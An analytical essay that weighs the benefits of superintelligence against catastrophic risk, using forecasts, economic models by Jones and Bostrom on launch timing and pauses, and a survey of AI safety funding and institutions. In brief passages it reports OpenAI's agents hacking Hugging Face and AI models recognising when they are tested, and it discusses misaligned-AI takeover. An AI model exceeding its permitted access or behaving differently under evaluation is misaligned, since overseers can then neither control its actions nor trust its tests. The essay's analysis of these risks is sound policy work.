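Even the rapid scenario describes AI at or somewhat above human level. LEAP's definition of artificial general intelligence is less demanding, requiring that a system outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. Survey designers have a good reason to stop near human level, because respondents can picture such a system and a panel can later judge whether it exists.

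The forecasts rest on a historical comparison that doesn't carry over to superintelligence. Factories took decades to adopt electricity partly because people had to redesign them, and a superintelligence might do the redesigning itself. In the theoretical models that Karger and colleagues review, growth can keep accelerating if AI automates both production and research, and some writers discuss growth of around 30% a year. The median forecast in each of the survey's groups was far lower. But some bottlenecks might remain however intelligent the system was. Researchers might still have to wait years to learn whether a treatment slows ageing, and whoever controlled the treatment could refuse to share it.

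The medians also provide very little information about superintelligence, because most respondents probably think it unlikely within the period. The upper end of their forecasts is a little more informative. LEAP's median expert thinks that if AI progress is rapid, there is a 10% chance that advanced economies will grow by at least 10% a year in 2050. On average, experts also gave an 11% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to the rise of humans. They did not say what life expectancy or income would be in that future, but researchers could ask them in a follow-up survey.

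For some benefits, an assessor can avoid the problem by calculating a ceiling. Philipson and colleagues did this for cancer when they valued complete success without asking how anyone would achieve it. If slow progress would leave 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, no AI system could prevent more than that number that year. Progress in the rapid scenario would already prevent 70% of them, so superintelligence could prevent at most about 500,000 more. Income and knowledge have no such obvious ceiling, and the forecasts give almost no guidance on how much more a superintelligence could add to them.

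## Weighing risks against benefits

LEAP's median forecasts for 2100 put the risk of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and American life expectancy at 85 and 95 years. Years of life provide a common unit for the two differences. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 820 million of the 8.2 billion people alive today, who have roughly 40 years left on average. The extra risk therefore costs, in expectation,

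0.08 × 820 million × 40 years ≈ 2.6 billion life-years

If everyone alive gained ten years, the benefit would be

8.2 billion × 10 years = 82 billion life-years

or about 31 times the loss.

### What would reverse the result

This calculation uses a loss close to the minimum and a generous estimate of the gain. LEAP's forecast covers only Americans, and ten more years for 340 million people is just 3.4 billion life-years. The forecast is also for death rates in 2100, when most of today's adults will have died. The table shows how the totals change under other assumptions.

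| Assumption | Expected loss (billion life-years) | Gain (billion life-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills 10%, and everyone gains ten years | 2.6 | 82 |
| Catastrophe means extinction | 26 | 82 |
| Extinction, and only the richest sixth of humanity gains | 26 | 14 |
| Extinction, and slow progress brings the same gain 20 years later | 26 | 12 |
| Extinction, counting everyone who would live in the next 200 years | 131 | 82 |

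Assuming that every catastrophe is an extinction does not reverse the result by itself, but it does when combined with any of the other three changes. In the fourth row, rapid progress benefits only the people who would die during the 20-year delay, about 62 million a year. But the extinction assumption, which applies to the second to fifth rows, is too pessimistic. If only a quarter of catastrophes were extinctions, as the AI experts' medians in the 2022 tournament suggest, the expected loss to people now alive would be about 8.5 billion life-years, less than the gain in the third or fourth row.

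The last row assumes that later generations would get the longer lives anyway. If they would get them only through rapid progress, every generation gains from it. With a constant number of births, rapid progress then gives an expected 85.5 years of life per person (a 90% chance of 95 years), slightly more than the 83.3 years from caution (a 98% chance of 85 years). Counting future people therefore does not automatically favour caution.

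None of these figures isolates the effect of faster AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress. If AI matched the best humans by 2030, that would suggest powerful AI is easier to build than most people thought. A law that slowed the leading companies would not make it harder to build, so the law might reduce the risk by much less than eight points and give up less than ten years of life expectancy. To estimate the effect of a slowdown, a survey would have to ask about a specific policy, such as a two-year limit on training larger models, and hold everything else fixed.

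### Growth against extinction

The life-years calculation ignores income. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, includes it by asking how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the economist's simplest model, using advanced AI for another year raises consumption by a proportion *g* but carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

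*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts an American life-year at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so *v* is now roughly 6. If AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% risk, another year of it costs 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption and brings in 10%. It is worth continuing until *v* reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, the cost is already 12%, and people should stop at once.

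How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, *γ*. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar halves if *γ* is 1 and falls to a quarter if *γ* is 2. With *γ* = 1 and a 1% yearly risk, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive and has a one in three chance of killing everyone. With *γ* = 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%.

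Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when people adopt the AI, and finds the highest risk worth taking. With *γ* = 2, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today. A year is worth 6 now and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and discounts the future by a further 1%, so the two rates together are 2%. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and the whole future is worth

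7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

With AI it grows by 10%, and the future is worth

7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

The gamble breaks even when the chance of survival times 341.7 equals 325, so the cut-off risk is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise the value of the future only to 350 and the cut-off to 7.1%.

Longer lives make far more difference. If AI also halves the death rate, the combined rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, the future is worth about 458, and the cut-off rises to 29%. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person, but an extra year of life does not lose value in the same way. The table gives Jones's cut-offs.

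| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The first row is a good reason to doubt low values of *γ*. When *γ* is exactly 1, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones himself finds unappealing.

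Halving the death rate in this model means living to 200 on average, a much larger gain than LEAP's experts forecast. If we use their figures instead (a life expectancy of 95 years rather than 85, and growth of 5% rather than 2%), the cut-off is about 9% with *γ* = 2 and 7% with *γ* = 3. An eight-point rise in the risk of extinction would therefore be close to the cut-off. The same rise in the risk of losing a tenth of humanity would be well below it, because it would raise each person's chance of dying by less than one percentage point.

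Jones acknowledges that the model treats the certain death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people consider extinction worse. The model also obscures a conflict between rich and poor, because people with very little have more to gain from growth and would reasonably accept a larger risk.

Jones also leaves out the option of making AI safer first. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to include pauses for safety work. An August 2025 update reports that the original code for finding the best pause contained an error, and that with the corrected code, pausing is the better choice in some cases. Because the debate relies so heavily on small models, it is worth checking their calculations before quoting their results.

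### What safety is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much people should pay to reduce the danger. Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP trying to avoid it. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per head ($85,000).

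The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

where *η* is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With *η* = 0.01, *δ* = 1% and *V* = 180, the answer is about 1.8% of GDP.

In the baseline case of Jones's full model, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This case assumes that the initial risk is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Counting one future generation as well raises the best amount to 29.5%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, but the best amount is zero in a third of them, usually because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

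The baseline is inconsistent with the paper's own value of life, $10 million. Spending a year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at that value. The model appears to include the safety bought by ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. If we include the cost of all ten years, even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Including one future generation raises that amount to about 2% of GDP.

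The general argument still holds if the risk is larger than 1%. With an initial risk of 5%, the AI Impacts median for extinction or severe disempowerment, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8% of GDP, even without counting future people. But the result depends heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk, which Jones had to assume. An assessor could learn more from estimating what the next billion dollars of safety research would achieve than from refining the value of a life.

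In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They object to the common alternative argument, which relies on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They think a democratic government cannot base its policy on that argument.

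### The best time for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that age about 0.07% of people in rich countries die each year, which implies an average life of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the average person now has 40 years left, launching a superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy when

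(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%.

This does not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. At a 96% risk, the average is 56 years, more than the 40 expected without superintelligence, but everybody dies in 24 cases out of 25. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that could only double the years they had left. The cut-off also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%, and with the ten years in LEAP's forecast it would be 20%.

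A choice between launching now and never launching is also unrealistic, so Bostrom adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. Suppose people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and the risk of catastrophe falls at a yearly rate *r*. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Below that level, another year of safety work saves fewer lives than are lost by waiting. The table shows the formula's results for Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400.

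| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

With a starting risk of 50%, the wait is longest when safety improves at the middle rate. This is because waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and the work is soon done if it improves very quickly.

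Bostrom's formula overstates the harm of waiting because its initial death rate is too high. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40 a year, so 2.5% of people die in the first year. The actual figure is about 0.76% of the world's population, based on 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. Most people alive today are not close to death, and the rate will rise only as they age. If we use 0.76% and the risk falls by 10% a year, the launch should wait until the risk is about 6%, not 19%. Starting from 20%, that takes roughly a decade instead of eight months. Bostrom's approach still favours an eventual launch, but with realistic death rates it supports much longer delays than the paper suggests.

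Caring less about the distant future generally favours a later launch of superintelligence, unless life afterwards would be so much better that impatient people want it sooner. Treatments for ageing that did not need superintelligence would also strengthen the case for waiting, since more people would live to see a safer launch. People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable, so giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

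Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the most detailed version of the model, nobody knows the true risk, and the system undergoes repeated safety tests. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they do not, with no fixed launch date.

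Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that gambles with a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. Selfish actors would accept even more risk, because they count only their own survival. Better safety techniques might therefore lead a selfish developer to launch sooner, so they would not always reduce the total risk.

### People who do not exist yet

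Bostrom's earlier work reached almost the opposite conclusion by counting future people. As *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* summarises it, humanity could spread through space and eventually support more than 10²³ lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than saving billions of people through faster progress. About 62 million people would die during a year's delay. If 10²³ future lives are at stake, the delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in 1.6 quadrillion. Bostrom's newer approach thus supports launching at almost any risk, while his earlier one supports waiting for almost any improvement in safety, mainly because only the earlier one counts future people.

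Neither extreme is a good guide to policy. Living people should not have to give up everything because of a short argument about the size of the universe, and it seems equally wrong to treat extinction as merely eight billion simultaneous deaths. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic compares Bostrom's approach to asking what a person should do if they want to live and do not mind whom they kill. That is unfair to philosophers who hold that morality concerns making people happy rather than creating more happy people. The critic's better point is that existing people care what happens to humanity after they die, so an analysis of their interests that leaves this out is incomplete.

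Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the approach as a complete view, but that it may be part of a better one. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. His critic answers that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and points to rules for storing nuclear waste over hundreds of years. Low spending on the far future is poor evidence of indifference to extinction, because most budget decisions do not affect whether humanity survives.

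Jan Kulveit similarly objects that the model counts years of healthy life and leaves out what people actually want, such as a world they can understand. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but thinks the effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

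Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would refuse the gamble even at risks far below those in Bostrom's models, and that overruling them would be paternalistic. He wants consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. A referendum on that scale is hard to imagine, but his objection has merit. Unlike a patient deciding whether to have surgery, a few companies or governments would be choosing for everyone, including people who would rather live an ordinary lifespan than take the risk.

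The surgery comparison also allows for only two outcomes, recovery or death. Several participants in the discussion fear that whoever controls a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, a possibility that matters even to someone who gives no weight to future people. As an illustration, if half of all failures led to 1,400 years of life as bad as a successful outcome would be good, the cut-off would fall from 97% to 65%.

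### When a mistake cannot be undone

Precaution is easiest to justify when acting too early does permanent harm and waiting too long does not. Someone who delays superintelligence can usually launch it later, but nobody can reverse extinction. Jones cites a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which adopting a powerful technology later can be best if its harms are partly irreversible.

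Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open, and it depends on learning something before making the choice. In this invented example, a system has an 85% chance of being safe. Launching it now gains 100 if it is safe and loses 400 if it is not, so the expected result is 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25. Waiting five years reduces the possible gain to 80.

| Situation | Launch now | Wait five years |
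|---|---|---|
| Tests will show whether the system is safe | 25 | 68 |
| Tests will show nothing | 25 | 8 |
| Tests will show whether it is safe, but the harm of launching now is reversible and costs only 20 | 82 | 68 |

Launching now is better than never launching, but waiting is much better than either if the tests work, because developers can then cancel an unsafe launch. If the tests are useless, waiting only reduces the benefit. If people could easily reverse the harm, the best way to learn would be to try the system. Delay is therefore justified only if the harm is irreversible and there is a realistic prospect of better information.

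Outcomes other than extinction could also be permanent. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, includes the possibility that advanced AI could fix a society's values in place for a very long time. The agenda suggests studying whether powerful actors could agree in advance to avoid steps that might be irreversible, such as settling space. It also raises the idea of a "long reflection", an extended period in which humanity would consider what future it wants before committing to one. This period would preserve options only if the institutions managing it could not use it to make their own power permanent.

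Delay also does permanent harm, because people who die in the meantime cannot benefit from a later launch. If superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies in a given year, a year's delay must lower the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. If it would have saved only one in ten of them, the threshold is about 0.08 points. A delay adopted as a precaution still causes this loss, even if the size of the loss is uncertain.

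Bostrom adds that a superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. LEAP's experts don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to provide much of this protection this century. With rapid progress, they put the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100, of which AI accounts for 10 percentage points. With slow progress, they put the AI risk at 2% and attribute about 30% of the total risk to AI, so the total is around 7%. Risks from other causes are therefore about 5% in both scenarios. This comparison is rough because it subtracts medians, and the rapid scenario does not necessarily include a superintelligence.

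A pause can also fail to reduce the risk. Development may move to less careful companies or to secret military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, progress may be dangerously fast when the pause ends. A temporary halt could also become a permanent ban that nobody chose. Bostrom therefore prefers that a leading developer use up its lead on safety work, since such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But the leading companies are only months apart, so this pause would be too short in cases where his own formula calls for years.

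A pause with an expiry date and a stated test for resuming would protect both options better than an open-ended halt. But the test would have to be good enough to change the decision, and such a test is harder to design when AI models recognise that they are being tested. Until researchers can design one, they should use much of any pause to work on it.

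## How the research field is organised

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, but only a minority of them were trying to find out how large the danger is. They work in universities, non-profits, governments and the AI companies themselves. Outside governments and companies, a handful of donors provide most of the money. These arrangements influence which risks researchers assess, who sees the evidence and who is free to criticise the results.

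### From the early institutes to the present mix

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes most thinking of this kind before 2000 as extremely speculative. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He meant to build a safe superintelligence because of the enormous good it could do, but the institute later turned to studying the dangers. In 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based in Berkeley.

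Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Martin Rees co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, having earlier placed the best-known forecasters of runaway AI progress on the "visionary fringe".

These organisations were tiny. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written after a 2015 conference on the subject, put the budgets of MIRI and the Oxford institute at about $1 million a year each. Elon Musk had just given another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, $10 million to distribute to researchers, about five times the combined annual budget of the two older institutes.

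Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) attracted talent and money to the field, and advances in neural networks gave researchers real systems to study. Burden et al. date the growth of experimental work from this period. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic built their own safety teams, and in 2023 the British and American governments set up institutes to test AI models. In 2024 the Oxford institute closed and MIRI moved from technical research to advocacy.

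The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million and computing power worth up to £5 million, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). The project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so even this government programme relies partly on companies whose models the institute tests.

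### How many people

The figure of 1,100 comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counts about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. It identifies organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimates from their websites how many staff worked on safety. The technical side had grown by about 21% a year.

This count covers people at organisations known for AI safety and misses many academics and Chinese groups. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical safety staff at about 18, not the ten on the list. The count also includes some people it shouldn't. The writer counted 25 people at one Cambridge centre, but a member guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of advanced AI. The total could easily be wrong by several hundred.

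A commenter on the analysis guessed, based only on staff numbers at a few companies and a count of papers, that the workforce making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year. If that is right, safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of the people working on AI.

Conference papers suggest the opposite trend. At the three leading machine-learning conferences, the share of accepted papers about AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Both trends can be real because many of these papers come from researchers outside safety organisations.

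Hardly any of this work estimates the overall risk. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted over the whole period, 657 were about interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), 55 tested for dangerous capabilities and eight dealt with strategy or forecasting. Forecasters mostly publish elsewhere, so the figure of eight understates their output. But staffing is similarly uneven. About 100 technical researchers worked on evaluations, half of them at the British institute, while AI Impacts had about three staff.

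### How much money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main donors. Manifund is itself a small funder, and many of the bulletin's figures are its best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
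| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |
| **Total** | **About $570 million** | **About $1.85 billion** |

The totals are probably somewhat too high. Some funders give to others on the list, so the same money can appear twice. Macroscopic's figure for 2026 also covers all its causes, which include animal welfare. Even if the true figure for 2026 were a third lower, it would be more than double the 2025 total.

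Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the total expected for 2026. It mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's funding for technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

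One couple provides a larger share of the money than the table shows, because Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is providing the rest.

AI companies have contributed much less to shared funds for outside research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million that leading developers and philanthropies set up in 2023, partly to support independent evaluations. That amount is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, and Manifund thinks the fund is winding down. But in October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years.

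### Who assesses what

No organisation is responsible for assessing superintelligence as a whole. The work is divided roughly as follows.

| Kind of assessment | Main producers | What readers get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the evidence | International AI Safety Report | A common account for governments | No overall probability of catastrophe |
| Company frameworks and risk reports | AI developers | Test results, safeguards and the developer's own judgement | The developer assesses its own product |
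| Outside tests and investigations | METR, Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute | Findings about particular models and incidents | The company controls access |
| Risk models | SaferAI, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley | Estimates of damage, or bands of severity and likelihood | Little data, especially on loss of control |
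| Surveys and forecasts | Forecasting Research Institute, AI Impacts, MIT | Probabilities of catastrophe | Nobody can check them in time |
| Arguments and economic models | Individual philosophers and economists | Conclusions that follow from stated assumptions | The assumptions may be wrong |

Forecasters, risk modellers and AI companies rarely use one another's work. Forecasters don't derive their probabilities from the risk models, and each company's reports cover only its own models, although much of the danger comes from competition between developers. A government that wants to know whether to slow AI down has to combine the findings itself.

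Outside investigators can get closer to the evidence than forecasters can, but only for as long as a company lets them. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited Redwood Research and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Outsiders learned far more from their public report than they otherwise would have. But six days is a short time to study such an attack, and no law required OpenAI to allow the visit.

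### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to make developers assess catastrophic risks but have said little about how. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing such risks and to summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also summarise for the state the risks from models they use internally. The law does not prescribe how to calculate the risks, so each developer may decide what counts as an adequate assessment.

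The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign the Code agree to model how each systemic risk could lead to harm and to estimate its probability and severity, in either numbers or words. The Code requires them to use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define the term and that researchers have not agreed on a definition either.

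Leaving the method open makes sense because the methods are immature, and a law that fixed one now might force companies to keep using it after researchers had found something better. But it also means two companies can both comply and produce assessments that nobody can compare. One might report a distribution of yearly damage, and the other might call the same danger "moderate".

Regulators could deal with this without choosing a method by requiring each developer to assess the same few scenarios and publish its assumptions. Outsiders could then see whether a low estimate came from a safer model or a more hopeful assumption. Bank regulators do something similar when they test every bank against the same hypothetical recession. The EU already has people who could write such scenarios. CAIS's *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* describes a panel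 of 60 members, chosen for expertise that includes evaluating models and assessing risk.

### What the field's leaders want

In February 2026, before the summit on existential risk, its organisers also asked attendees where the field should put its resources. Of the 59 whose answers are public, 43 wanted more resources devoted to the danger that people will use AI to take over, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents wanted slightly less devoted to takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected human-level AI after 2032 leaned strongly towards less, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more.

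Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed extra resources. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14.

Despite these answers, the leaders may still consider misaligned AI a serious danger, because the question was about changes from current spending and misaligned AI already receives much of the money. The wording was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one cause meant less for another, while others may have wanted to expand nearly everything.

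In their papers for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people rather than money. Coefficient Giving likewise reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its own lack of staff is the main limit on its grants. The growth figures support this, since the listed funders expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while the technical workforce had been growing by about a fifth each year.

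Money is still scarce for people whom the large funders don't know. In 2026, a new grant programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but it had only $1 million to give and funded 33. The leaders at the summit mostly run established organisations and may well find hiring harder than raising money, though a newcomer with a good idea could reasonably report the opposite. One respondent complained that most of the field's fellowships work as internship programmes for the AI companies. If that is right, more money for training might not relieve the staff shortage elsewhere.

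### Institutions the field lacks

The AI risk modelling workshop that produced the earlier findings on missing data also discussed who should build and check risk models. Some participants thought that developers should have to produce at least a basic risk model of their own systems. Outside evaluators would then test, challenge or extend it using independent information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer. Jackson and colleagues suggest studying whether evaluators should be assigned at random, which would stop a developer from choosing a lenient one.

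Participants wanted the public to learn the general findings and only trusted technical bodies to see the detailed scenarios and numbers, some of which could help an attacker. They also thought that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, and less sensitive. Restricting detail in this way makes sense for biological weapons, but the public then has to take the most important conclusions on trust, as it did with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

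Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, since a developer that reveals a danger before finding a remedy may face lawsuits and bad publicity. The workshop therefore proposed a "safe harbour", which would legally protect people and companies that report risks in good faith. Such a rule would need careful design, because if it protected a company from all liability for a danger it had reported, the company could report the problem to avoid having to fix it.

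Participants pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for reporting incidents. NASA runs it, so people in aviation can report mistakes without going directly to their regulator. This approach may not work as well for AI. A report about one of the thousands of flights that take off every day is easy to make anonymous, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a detailed account of a serious incident would often reveal which company was involved.

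A larger body could fill the most obvious gap in the present division of work by combining risk models from many groups, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate research. But the IPCC works by consensus, which lets governments press for cautious wording, and participants noted that it has tended to understate how fast the climate would change. AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to play down the risk. The body could counter this by publishing each group's estimate next to the combined one, so that readers could see how much disagreement the consensus had removed.

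Some of the people who wrote the workshop's report work for organisations that could receive money or authority under these proposals, so somebody with no stake in the result should estimate what the new bodies would cost and whether they would improve decisions. The proposals may still be right, and separating builders from auditors is standard in other dangerous industries.

### Dependence on donors and companies

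TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the share prices of AI companies. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects people made rich by AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Much of the new safety funding would then come from the owners of the companies under scrutiny, and it would shrink if the shares collapsed.

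The conflict of interest is more troubling than a collapse, which might also slow AI development and reduce the need for scrutiny. Martin notes that AI shares fell in the week after company leaders called for a slowdown. A donor who still held such shares could lose a fortune because of a report they had paid for.

Berger replies that philanthropy can act faster than government and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. He sees donors as paying for a public good until regulators are ready, and adds that the British and American government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. This is a fair defence of philanthropy as a temporary arrangement, but he says less about what should happen if governments get used to relying on it.

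Coefficient Giving has also tried to limit its own conflicts of interest. When it invests in AI or biosecurity companies to further its aims, it now normally donates the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. It has been attracting other donors too. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna, more than twice as much as the year before but still only about a fifth of its giving across all causes.

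Giving away shares removes a financial motive, but a single large funder still has influence. If Coefficient Giving's staff have a blind spot, much of the field may share it. Having several funders does not fully protect an organisation from this. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's main supporters, and all three are on Manifund's list.

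Some evidence suggests that the largest funder tolerates disagreement. Then called Open Philanthropy, it sought reviews of Carlsmith's argument for AI risk, including one from Thorstad, who thought the risk was tiny. It also funded the 2023 study in which half the participants were sceptics. These examples show that it will pay to hear sceptics, but not that a sceptical organisation could rely on it for long-term funding.

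Other arrangements would help more. Research organisations could refuse money from major AI companies and their employees, as Astralis does. Donors who hold AI shares could sell them before funding research on the companies. Long grants, such as Coefficient Giving's recent three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, protect researchers from sudden changes in a donor's wealth or opinions. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, could make its giving easier to judge by publishing a list of its recipients. It said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list by 1 November.

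### A narrow circle

Cremer and Kemp argued in 2021 that the study of existential risk relied on a moral outlook that most people do not share. In their view, researchers mixed the question of how likely humanity is to die out with the question of how valuable a technologically advanced future would be. They wanted the field to separate these questions, recruit more widely and put its policy recommendations through democratic procedures.

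Some commenters on the summit survey made a similar complaint about its method. One wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a set of ideas, encouraged them to read papers by prominent supporters of those ideas, polled them and then reported agreement among leaders. Another listed groups whose strongest critics of the consensus should attend, including pause campaigners, MIRI and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the listed groups were decently represented.

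The organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, but replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the papers and that their answers varied widely. This is a better reply to the charge that the papers swayed the vote than to the objection about who was invited, because people can disagree about the size of a risk while sharing the assumptions that make it seem important.

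The same people also hold several roles. Yudkowsky, Soares and Mowshowitz are among the 15 evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new programme whose organisers expect to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Critch sits on the two-person board of the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. People who know the subject well are obvious choices to judge proposals, and a small field has few of them. But a young researcher who thinks one of them is badly wrong may hesitate to publish the criticism.

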